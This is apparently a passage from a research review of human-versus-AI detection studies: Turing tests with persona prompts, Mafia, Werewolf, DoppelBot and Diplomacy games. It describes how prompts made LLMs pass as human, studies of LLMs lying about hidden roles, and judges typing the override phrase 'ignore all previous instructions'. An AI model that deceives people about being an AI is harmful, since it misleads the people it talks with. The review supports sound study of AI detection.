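A model's messages to its opponent can reveal that it is an AI in ways that a choice between F and J can't. The model may write too much or too politely, or show knowledge that few people have. The students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may have recognised GPT-4 this way. But researchers can instruct a model to hide these signs, and such instructions seem to have changed players' guesses much more than asking the model to predict the next move did.

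### Picking the human in a split-screen chat

Jones and Bergen measured the effect of telling a program to sound human in three-party Turing tests (preprint March 2025, journal publication May 2026). A judge chatted with a person and the program in side-by-side windows, and both tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The judge could send each of them one short message at a time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human, rate their confidence and give a reason. The program waited before each reply, and longer for longer messages, so that its speed would not reveal that it was a program.

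The researchers ran the test with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and then with 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human in the other window, and got no feedback on their guesses between rounds. The median game lasted just over four minutes and contained eight messages.

The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told every LLM that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and information that participants had in common, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. Some versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The versions without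 a persona were still told to seem human, but not how to do it.

The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

| Program | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
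| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more than half of the time, which gives the d′ of about −0.9 from the earlier example. The result for LLaMa is less clear. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because its rate was not significantly below 50%, but the students picked it in 45% of only 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 36%. They may therefore have been able to tell LLaMa from a person in up to 64% of games.

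Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but are less able to work out what that takes. The prompt had also mattered in earlier tests. In the public online game described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, players took GPT-4 for a human 6% of the time with one prompt and 24% with another, though the 6% figure comes from only 18 games.

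Jones and Bergen chose their persona because it did best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven LLMs. The main study used new games, so this selection doesn't inflate the 73%. But the result is for a prompt chosen for its performance, and other personas might do much worse.

Turing set a lower bar in a passage quoted at the start of *Human or Not?*, predicting that in about 50 years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even without the persona, as judges identified the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. GPT-4o (79%) and ELIZA (77%) did not meet it.

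### What the judges asked and noticed

Most judges chatted as they might with any stranger. They made small talk about jobs or daily life in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games. They asked the witness directly whether it was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Asking about the weather or about human experiences helped judges least. Jones and Bergen point out that LLMs learn from much text in which people describe falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so such answers may be easy to imitate. Judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried a known phrase for overriding a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better at spotting AIs anyway.

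When judges explained their choice, 27% of their reasons were about writing style, such as a typo, and 23% were about the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some judges could only say that one witness felt right. Judges were most accurate when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. An LLM can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person, so to pass as human it sometimes has to say it doesn't know.

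The persona prompt directly changes the model's style, but Jones and Bergen argue that slang and lower-case letters can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, because in this format the model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. Their argument is weaker if judges give style a lot of weight, because a judge who expects people to write casually and programs to write properly will prefer a slangy program to a person who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

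Judges' expectations of AI helped ELIZA, a crude program, reach 23%. Some chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

### How players exposed AI debaters in 2024

In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) recorded what gave AIs away to people who, unlike judges in a Turing test, had not been told that a program was taking part. Students at an American university spent an hour debating which diet best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Each game had six players, who talked in private one-to-one text chats and earned points for changing each other's minds and for ending up in the majority.

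Ten games had only human players, ten had only LLM agents, and 17 had three of each. The agents wrote their messages with GPT-4 or Llama 2, and each had a persona made up of a favourite diet and settings for stubbornness, confidence and grammar. The researchers revealed the agents to the human players only after the game.

The researchers searched the human players' messages for words such as "bot" and "ChatGPT" to find accusations. Fourteen people (27%) in the mixed games identified an agent, across nine of the 17 games. The games with only humans had one false accusation. Players who spotted an agent didn't always tell the others. People in the mixed games showed no preference for talking to humans.

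In 21 conversations between a person and an agent, the person accused the agent of being an AI. In eight of these the person was already looking for AIs, and in the other 13 something the agent did prompted the accusation. The researchers traced six of the 13 to faults in how the system ran the conversation. One agent stopped abruptly because it had used up its message allowance, two answered themselves, two greeted their partner again partway through, and one was confused about an earlier conversation. In the other seven, the agent's messages were too long, too formal or too confident, or repeated the same phrases.

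Better software could remove the first group of faults, and a persona prompt that asks for short, casual messages deals with much of the second, so the agents of 2024 are a poor guide to how easily people would spot a current model. The same data also show that an AI can differ from a human partner without anyone identifying it. People changed their minds after 13% of their completed conversations with other people but only 3% of those with agents.

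### Describing pictures to a partner

In a debate or a Turing test, a model mainly has to write plausible messages. The picture-description game of Jones and colleagues also requires the two players to develop a shared way of talking. This makes it more like the Battle of the Sexes, because both games reward partners who settle on a convention and keep to it.

Both players see the same ten figures, each made from simple geometric shapes and vaguely resembling a person. In every round, one player describes a marked figure and the other tries to pick it out. They then learn whether the choice was right and swap roles. Over 50 rounds, each figure comes up once in every block of ten. Two people typically start with long descriptions and end with short names, such as "the ice skater".

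The first experiment compared pairs of people, people paired with GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5s. GPT-5 ran at its "low" reasoning setting and received the same instructions as the participants, plus some on how to format its answers.

| Pair | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
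| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |

Two copies of GPT-5 became almost perfect partners, so the model could form conventions, but it formed them differently from people. Pairs of people used comparisons like the ice skater in 68% of their descriptions, while pairs of GPT-5s mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with comparisons. When paired with a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. Of the people who played with GPT-5, 83% thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who played with a person.

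In the humanlike prompt for their second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They tested the prompt in simulated games between two copies of GPT-5 and revised it until the descriptions resembled those of people. They then collected 39 sessions with the default GPT-5, 39 with the humanlike version and 32 with pairs of people.

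The new prompt worked as intended. Descriptions in GPT-5's games with people became about as short as those in games between two people, with a similar share of comparisons, and GPT-5 kept more of the wording that had worked. 59% of participants took this version for a person, compared with 12% for the default version and 84% for real people.

The prompt had much less effect on the game itself. Pairs with the humanlike GPT-5 chose correctly slightly more often than pairs with the default version (p = 0.04), but far less often than two people did (p < 0.001). When a figure came up again, they also shared less vocabulary than human pairs. Their score on a common measure of text overlap was significantly lower than that of human pairs, and higher than with the default prompt, but not significantly. Participants rated the humanlike GPT-5 as more helpful and adaptable than the default one, but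 still rated human partners higher.

Participants had up to 50 rounds of feedback on a partner who kept misunderstanding them, and most still thought it was a person. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may not be sensitive to an AI's systematic failures. Participants might also have attributed the errors to a human partner who was careless or saw the figures differently. If those who guessed "AI" had made more mistakes with their partner than those who guessed "human", that would suggest the failures did affect their guesses.

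### Two people and a chatbot in one conversation

*ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), includes the first results of the Turing Game by Lewandowski and colleagues. Two people share a chat with an AI and win only if both correctly identify it. If they guessed independently at random, they would win a quarter of games. They have no time limit.

People won 76% of the games that ended in a win for one side. Both players must be right to win, so each was right in at least 76% of these games. This figure excludes the quarter of all games in which somebody surrendered. If everyone who surrendered did so because they couldn't tell, and those games count as losses, the people's share falls to 54%, which is still about twice what guessing would achieve.

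The chatbots had personas too. Lewandowski and colleagues' example prompt describes James, a 23-year-old economics student who grew up in Manhattan, isn't especially polite and writes short messages a little like a teenager's. This is close to the character that worked so well for GPT-4.5, but people usually won. One reason may be that a chatbot in a group has to judge when to speak and whom a message is for, as well as what to write. The people could also cooperate, and they had come to play a detection game, some of them at a technology and arts festival in Austria. The researchers don't say which LLMs they used for their three chatbots, so a weaker model could explain part of the difference.

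Players were right about 80% of the time once a game had lasted two or three minutes or reached 15 to 20 messages, and their accuracy didn't clearly improve in longer games. This doesn't show how much an extra minute would help a given player, because players decided when to stop. Some may have voted early because the chatbot had blundered, and others may have kept talking because they couldn't decide.

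Lewandowski and colleagues also want the best players to count most when they rate a chatbot. Each player's rating starts at 1:

rating = (wins + 11) / (losses + 11)

The formula gives less weight to games further back than roughly the last hundred. A game's weight in the chatbot's score is the product of the amounts by which the two players' ratings exceed 1, so a game has no weight if either player has lost as often as they have won. This weighting lowered one chatbot's score from about 25% to 12%. The drop suggests that skilled players are much harder to fool, but the researchers warn that they have few games so far. The result could also be partly circular, because players earn high ratings by beating the same chatbots that the ratings are used to judge.

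### Comparing style prompts with reasoning prompts

SCoT changed GPT-4's choices, while the persona and humanlike prompts changed the tone, vocabulary and length of a model's messages. In the picture game, the style prompt strongly affected whether people thought their partner was human, but it had only a small effect on how well the pair played.

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare directly because some participants judged one partner and others chose between two. The bell-curve model from earlier puts them on a common scale, measuring how many standard deviations a prompt shifts the impressions the AI makes. For choices between two partners, the difference between the z values again has to be multiplied by √2.

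| Added instruction | Model and task | Rate without and with it | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the other player's move (SCoT) | GPT-4, games without messages | odds of "human" multiplied by about 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Persona | LLaMa-3.1-405B, five-minute chat | 38% to 56% | 0.6 |
| Persona | GPT-4.5, five-minute chat | 36% to 73% | 1.4 |
| Humanlike descriptions | GPT-5, picture game | 12% to 59% | 1.4 |

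The style prompts moved people's impressions two to five times as far as the reasoning prompts did. Reasoning prompts may still matter, because a prompt has little room to change impressions through ten choices between two letters, and the tasks, models and participants all differ between the rows. The doubts about the statistics for the guesses in the first row's experiment also apply to that row.

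The picture game offers a hint about how reasoning and style instructions might combine. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but without style instructions few people took it for a person. In that game, reasoning didn't make up for an unhuman way of writing. This is only a hint, because the game didn't include a version of GPT-5 without reasoning.

To separate the effects of SCoT and a persona, researchers would have to compare four groups of players, facing either the plain model, the model with SCoT, the model with a persona, or the model with both. None of the experiments described here does this. The closest is Wang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, in which GPT-4 both chatted and made choices, but all three of their prompts changed its goal.

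An experiment could cross SCoT with a human-like persona in the Battle of the Sexes, with a short message before each round. If people judge mostly by the writing, SCoT would add little once the model had a persona. The two could instead strengthen each other, because a friendly message that proposes taking turns looks suspicious if the same player then picks its favourite option ten times in a row. The experiment would need about 1,700 participants, with one guess each, to reliably detect that SCoT raised the log-odds of a "human" guess by 0.54 in one style condition and not at all in the other.

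### Would longer chats or better judges make a difference?

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short tests with casual participants underestimate people's ability to tell AIs from humans. It criticizes *Human or Not?*, whose players correctly identified a bot 60% of the time. They had two minutes and about four or five messages each, and they talked with only one partner, so they couldn't compare an AI with a person. On this view, the results show only that AIs can pass a very simple version of the test, at which people don't do well.

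Jones and Bergen's design already addresses part of this objection, because their judges saw a human and a program together. They then repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and no longer let judges end a game early. The median conversation with a witness had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave GPT-5 the same persona prompt. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

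The figure for GPT-5 has a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 67% and only just reached significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05). Judges therefore did no better than chance against GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse, even with three times as long to talk. It is less certain that GPT-5 seemed more human than real people.

Extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, the share who took LLaMa for the human fell from 65% with five minutes to 56% with fifteen, and the share for ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be due to chance (p is about 0.1 for both), but both are in the same direction. The fall from 76% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 can't be attributed to time, because the model changed as well.

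Fifteen-minute tests with ordinary participants are weak evidence of how well experts or people with something at stake would do. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges, rewards for correct answers, practice with feedback, and tests of an hour or more to future work. They found that people who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. The students did better than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still judged GPT-4.5, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games.

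*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* provides some evidence on the effect of practice because it reports results from players' first games separately. For four of the weaker GPT-4 prompts, the published rates imply that players said "human" in about 28% of 79 first games and 12% of 85 later ones. Experienced players may have learned what to look for, but they may also have come to expect an AI every time. The researchers had already removed more than 2,000 games because some players had met so many AIs in a row that they seemed to assume the next opponent would be one too. Comparing how often new and experienced players recognised real humans would help to tell these explanations apart.

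Jones and Bergen also propose teaching people the strategies that worked best, such as trying to override the model's instructions. A judge in an experiment can type nonsense at a stranger without consequences, but doing so in an ordinary online game might annoy a human partner. Whoever runs the AI could also prepare it for the most common tricks.

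## Can players find the AI in a group game of deception?

Players in a group game can compare several people's messages and question a suspect together. But they have less time for each player than a judge in a one-to-one chat, and in a game like Mafia most of them are trying to find liars rather than AIs. When Eckhaus and colleagues asked people after each Mafia game which player was the AI, about 60% of the answers were correct, roughly four times the rate expected from guessing. In another game, middle-school students whose only aim was to catch AIs cast 79% to 87% of their votes correctly, but guessing would also have scored well in that game.

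### How the Mafia agent decides when to speak

Eckhaus and colleagues built their agent on Llama-3.1-8B, a small LLM from Meta, with one prompt for deciding when to speak and another for writing the message. The wording of the first prompt depends on how much the agent has talked so far. If it has sent less than an equal share of the messages (1/n, with n players left in the game), the prompt encourages it to be as talkative as the others. If it has sent more, the prompt instructs it to let the others have their turn.

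The second prompt asks for one very short sentence, and the typing delay is about one second per word. The conversation can move on before the agent's message arrives, as often happens to people who type slowly.

The researchers wanted the agent to avoid extremes. In their games, players voted out the most talkative person in the chat far more often than anyone else. People under suspicion also talk more to defend themselves, so this doesn't prove that talking attracts votes.

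The 64 participants played 21 games in total, and each took part in 2.25 on average. They sent 2,347 messages and the agent sent 211. Everyone received a new character name for each game, which made it harder to recognise players from earlier games.

### How often players found it

After each game, Eckhaus and colleagues asked the human players which character was the AI, and 59.6% of the answers were right. This is much better than chance. The average game had 7.86 players, so each person had 6.86 others to choose from, and a random guess would have been right about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people struggled to detect the agent, since they failed more than 40% of the time.

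Under the bell-curve model from earlier, if everyone accuses the player who seems least human, being right 59.6% of the time in a group of this size corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. Players therefore detected the agent better than participants in the picture-description game detected the humanlike GPT-5 (0.8), but not as well as those participants detected the default GPT-5 (2.2). Someone with a d′ of 1.5 choosing between one human and one AI would be right about 86% of the time.

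The sample is small, with at most about 144 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 52% to 68%. The true uncertainty is larger because the answers within a game all concern the same agent in the same chat, where one mistake can reveal it to the whole group. Even so, the result is far above 15%. The published figure also combines people's first games with later ones, and the researchers revealed the AI after every game, so anyone who played again had an idea of how it wrote.

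### Good timing, long messages

The agent's timing was close to that of people, but what it wrote was less convincing. It sent about as many messages as the human players did and left similar gaps between its messages and those of others, though its gaps varied slightly less.

| Average per player | Human players | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a day phase | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Words per message | 4.2 | 10.7 |
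| Different words used in a game | 32 | 67 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The prompt asked for short, casual messages and told the model never to repeat itself, so the agent did not fully follow either instruction. Its messages were two and a half times as long as people's, which was a strong clue. If average message length roughly follows a bell curve for both humans and the agent, the agent wrote the longest messages in more than 80% of games. A player who accused whoever wrote the most words per message would have beaten the 59.6% that people achieved. Players may have missed this clue because they were reading the messages for signs of a mafia member.

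The participants' ratings show the same difference between timing and content. Once they knew which player was the AI, they gave it 3.2 out of 5 for its timing, 3.0 for the relevance of its messages and 2.6 for how human it seemed. They might have scored it higher before they knew.

Eckhaus and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the agent's messages from those of people. It reached an F1 of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. People wrote 92% of the messages, so if the F1 measures how well the classifier finds human messages, a program that labelled every message human would already score 0.96. If it measures how well the classifier finds the agent's messages, 0.98 is excellent. The researchers don't say which one they mean, and they don't mention testing the classifier on messages it had not trained on. Some participants were not native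 English speakers, which may have made their messages easier to separate from the model's.

The agent also won about as often as people did, both as a bystander and as a mafia member. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as a further sign that its timing was humanlike. But if the program dealt the roles at random, the agent would have been a mafia member in only about five of the 21 games. Teammates also win together, so an agent can win because its teammates played well.

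### Students against their own imitators

In DoppelBot, the game in *Detecting AI Impostors*, the AIs are the hidden team, so the meaning of a vote is unambiguous. In this version, three students play with three AIs. Each student first fills in a form with their name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and a fun fact, which the program uses to create an imitator that claims to be that student. All six players appear under code names such as Fox. Every round starts with a question that everyone must answer, such as which superpower they would choose. The players then have 100 seconds to chat before the students vote.

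Each imitator runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and deals with a new message in up to three steps:

- **Respond.** The model reads the chat and decides whether the imitator should reply. It also gives a reason, for example that someone has accused the imitator of being an AI.
- **Write.** If the decision is yes, the model uses that reason to write a plain reply of one to ten words.
- **Restyle.** The model rewrites the reply to match the spelling, capital letters and punctuation in the messages that the real student has sent. A cheerful remark about ramen might lose its capitals and gain a few extra vowels.

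The Mafia agent adapted to the style of the whole chat, while these imitators each copied one person. At the start of a game, the imitators have little to copy, so they fall back on a default style without capitals or punctuation.

Students at a summer camp played the game on two days. Before playing on the second day, they interviewed each other and filled in worksheets about the slang they used and what they liked to talk about. The researchers gave this information to the AI imitators, whose messages then became more similar to those of the students they were copying. Even so, 86.7% of the students' votes correctly identified an AI on the second day, up from 79.3% on the first, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

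At the start of a game, each student faces five other players, three of them AIs, so a random vote picks an AI 60% of the time. This chance level falls to 50% if the students remove an AI, because two of the four other players are then AIs. It rises to 75% if they remove a fellow student, because three of the four are then AIs.

These figures don't account for how easily students can recognise their own imitator, which is the player claiming their name. A student who votes for that player is right without having judged anybody else. Identifying the other students' imitators is harder. Two of the remaining four players are AIs, so chance is 50%. The published accuracy combines votes for a student's own imitator with votes for other players, so it doesn't show how well students could tell a classmate from that classmate's imitator.

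Recognising their own imitators was also not enough for the students to win. If each student votes for a different AI, nobody has a majority and all the AIs stay in the game. The game has three rounds and each removes at most one player, so the students have to agree on an AI every time to remove all three. To do that, they have to trust each other's claims about who is who, but an imitator can make the same claims.

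### Did the students learn to spot AIs?

Two researchers who had seen the game before read the full transcripts afterwards, with no time limit, and identified the AIs with 91.9% accuracy for the first day and 92.3% for the second. *Detecting AI Impostors* argues from these similar scores that the second day's games were not much easier, and that the students improved because they had learned. But the researchers' accuracy was already above 90% on the first day's games, so easier games could not have raised it much.

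The students may also have become better at recognising each other without becoming better at spotting AIs in general. Some did not know their teammates at first and got to know them over the day as they played.

A regression on 215 votes found a significant gain on the second day (p ≤ 0.05), but its statistics are doubtful. The paper describes the coefficients as log-odds and gives the baseline a standard error of 0.107, which is below the minimum of about 0.14 possible for log-odds with 215 yes-or-no votes. The coefficients may be on another scale, and until someone checks, the p of 0.10 is a safer guide to how strong the evidence is.

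The change in what students wrote is clearer. The researchers sorted messages into categories and compared the two days.

| Type of message | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating votes | 12.6% | 24.4% |
| Using something the AI couldn't know | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| Irrelevant or chaotic | 37.7% | 9.0% |

One student asked what colour the wall was, which the other students could answer because they were in the same room, while the AIs had only text. The same student asked how many people were in the chat and found that the AI would answer six, while the students knew that only three of the players were people. Another asked for a player's full last name. One student told the others not to answer questions, which may have helped because students had noticed that the AIs always replied first.

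In interviews, students also described signs they had noticed without testing for them. The imitators repeated themselves and insisted on being the real person faster than anybody could type. They mentioned the hobbies from the form, which friends have no reason to do because they already know each other's hobbies. One used the slang word "fam", which a student said nobody had used for about three years.

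Writing style was a less reliable sign. Some students thought that good grammar and spelling indicated an AI, and voted out classmates who wrote carefully. One student removed two humans in the first game, one for spamming the chat and another for "talking like an AI". Another student enjoyed pretending to be an AI, which could have made the votes less accurate even if everyone else was good at recognising the actual AIs.

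The questions that worked also depend on the setting. Asking about the wall is useless among strangers online, and a developer could tell the AI what the room looks like or have it avoid such questions. Asking about something outside the chat should still work whenever the players share something the AI can't access. Part of the second day's improvement may also come from better coordination rather than from each student judging better, because one student can persuade the other two.

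### What votes against a suspected liar measure

In Mafia and Werewolf, players vote on who is lying about their role, not on who is an AI. Two 2026 studies measure only how well an AI hides its role.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well LLMs and people deceive others in Mafia. They had ten copies of GPT-4o play 35 games among themselves, and used transcripts of 28 earlier games between people. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, read the transcripts without seeing the players' roles and named two players as mafia members. It found at least one mafia member in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones, compared with 38% and 40% for random guesses. It found both in 8% of the AI transcripts and 13% of the human ones.

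Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The averages include several versions of the same game, cut off after the first, second, third or fourth day, which turned 35 AI games into 111 transcripts and 28 human games into 87. Even if all of these were separate games, a difference this large between the AI and human games would arise by chance more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The difference also reversed in the transcripts that ran to the fourth day, where GPT-4-Turbo found a mafia member in seven of nine AI games and five of eight human games.

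The result concerns lying and doesn't show whether the LLM players could pass for human. The LLMs wrote about 269 messages of 110 words each per game, or nearly 30,000 words, while the people wrote about 430 words per game. Anyone who saw both kinds of transcript could easily tell them apart by length, even if the LLMs were perfect at hiding which of them belonged to the mafia. The judge was also an LLM, and people might notice different signs of lying.

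In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a Werewolf agent of the same name with human players. The agent processes video of what people say and do, infers the other players' likely roles, and responds through a talking avatar. During training, the researchers took evidence the model had cited out of the game record and asked for its conclusion again. If the conclusion stayed the same, the model lost points for citing evidence it didn't need.

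Sixteen volunteers each played five games as the only human, against four AI agents of different kinds. On average, they voted against CaM-Wolf 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.88 for ReAct, the most basic agent, where 1 is the maximum. Zhang and colleagues take the low number as a sign that CaM-Wolf avoided suspicion and earned people's trust. Because every opponent was an AI, the votes can't show whether anyone took CaM-Wolf for a person.

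The votes may reflect more than suspicion about roles. A five-player game can have at most two werewolves, since three would outnumber the other players. If the roles were random, ReAct was a werewolf in no more than 40% of its games, but the volunteers voted against it about twice as often as that. They must often have voted against it when it was a villager, probably because it argued or played badly. In a game with human players too, an agent like this could be voted against often without anyone having identified it as an AI.

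### Experienced players who judged everyone

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 14 people play nine-player games of Werewolf with AIs and judge whether every other participant was a human or an AI. Each of the 14 had played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf. In 20 of the study's games, one team was all human and the other was all AI. In another 30, two to seven people played with a random mix of AI agents.

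| Agent | How it works | Judged to be an AI | Average win rate against AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt to reason step by step | 76.6% | 50% |
| Mix | A separate program chooses the strategy and an LLM writes the speeches | 76.1% | 55% |
| SFT-72b | LLM trained on expert players' games | 53.0% | 55% |
| MaKTO | SFT-72b with further training on good and bad decisions | 48.9% | 61% |

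Mix won more often than GPT-4o, but people recognised both equally often, so better strategy by itself did not make an agent seem human. Training on expert players' games accounts for about 24 of the 28 points between the detection rates of GPT-4o and MaKTO. Ye and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high detection rate to how it spoke and voted. The trained models had learned experienced players' jargon, such as "goldwater" for a player found innocent by someone with the power to check roles.

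The experts had also written down their reasoning, and the models learned to reproduce it. Before speaking, the models list the roles they expect the other players to have and how they intend to vote. This resembles a social reasoning prompt, because the model judges other players before it acts. But the same training taught the models to speak like experts, so it's impossible to tell how much the reasoning contributed. GPT-4o also reasoned before acting, and people still recognised it about three times out of four.

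Ye and colleagues write that 48.9% is below chance and that MaKTO therefore passes this version of the Turing test. But the published figures cover only the AIs and don't include how often players correctly judged each other to be human. If they did so 80% of the time, their d′ for MaKTO would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell the difference reasonably well, whereas at 51% it would be about zero.

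The researchers also say that the players did not know beforehand that AIs would take part. That can be true only of each person's first game, since being asked who was an AI reveals that AIs are playing. The 14 players filled at least 150 places in the 50 games, an average of more than ten each. In the 20 games between a human team and an AI team, the werewolves were either all humans or all AIs. Anyone who realised this could use signs of AI to find the werewolves, or use players' roles to identify the AIs.

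### Diplomacy players who had no warning

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, is the best-known case of an AI among unsuspecting players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how Cicero infers other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations. Cicero predicts what the others will do, plans its moves accordingly, and writes messages to win support for its plan. Unlike an LLM with an added prompt, it has a separate system for predicting and planning moves.

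Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that an AI was in their game. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to negotiate differently with a program. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

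According to SciTechDaily, a science news site, Cicero played against 82 people, and the researchers saw no message during the games suggesting that anyone believed they were playing with an AI. Players had repeated chances to become suspicious, since each faced Cicero about three times on average over 40 seven-player games of Diplomacy.

This is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been, because players who suspected an AI may have kept quiet. Others may have found a message strange but attributed it to an odd human player, since they had no reason to consider an AI. In the diet debates of Flamino and colleagues, where people also weren't warned about AI, 27% identified an agent, though those agents made obvious mistakes.

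The players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* knew that Cicero was in the game, and usually identified it. This suggests that players who looked for signs of the AI could find them. Comparing the two sets of games doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because they also had different players, and the later researchers asked for a judgement instead of waiting for an accusation. To isolate it, researchers would have to warn a random half of the players and ask everyone the same question at the end.

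### Social reasoning is still untested in these games

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a social reasoning prompt changes how often human players recognise an AI in Werewolf, Avalon, Among Us or a similar game. Several agents reason about what other players believe, but the tests with people mostly don't measure whether players can identify the AI. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2026), for example, describes an agent that uses an LLM for conversation and a separate probability model to form beliefs about the other players. It won 67% of its games in a study with human players, who rated it more highly than their human teammates. A good rating doesn't mean that people took the agent for a human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study by Wang and colleagues, students rated GPT-4 as more cooperative than people but still leaned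 towards "not human".

A reasoning step could help or hurt an agent's disguise. An agent that predicts whom the others suspect may make accusations that fit the conversation, where a simpler one would seem confused. But it may also write longer and more carefully argued messages, while people's messages in the Mafia chat averaged about four words. An agent that tracks every vote and contradiction may also seem too thorough for a person in a two-minute discussion.

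Researchers could test this with the Mafia agent, because Eckhaus and colleagues have published their code. They could compare a version that predicts each player's suspicions before writing a message with one that does not, keeping the instructions on style and timing the same. Detecting a fall in correct guesses from 60% to 50% would take about 390 answers per version, or at least 56 games with each, compared with 21 games in the whole original study.

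*Detecting AI Impostors* and the Mafia study can't show how often players suspect each other when no AI is present. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) used a design that could. Its 160 participants signed a consent form warning that AI agents might lie in the game. Twenty teams of seven people each played 30 games in random order, ten with an AI agent replacing one person, ten with a plain LLM replacing one person, and ten with only humans. If researchers used a design like this and privately asked everyone after each game which players were AIs, they would learn how often the same people accuse a program and how often they accuse each other. They could also see whether people improve with practice.
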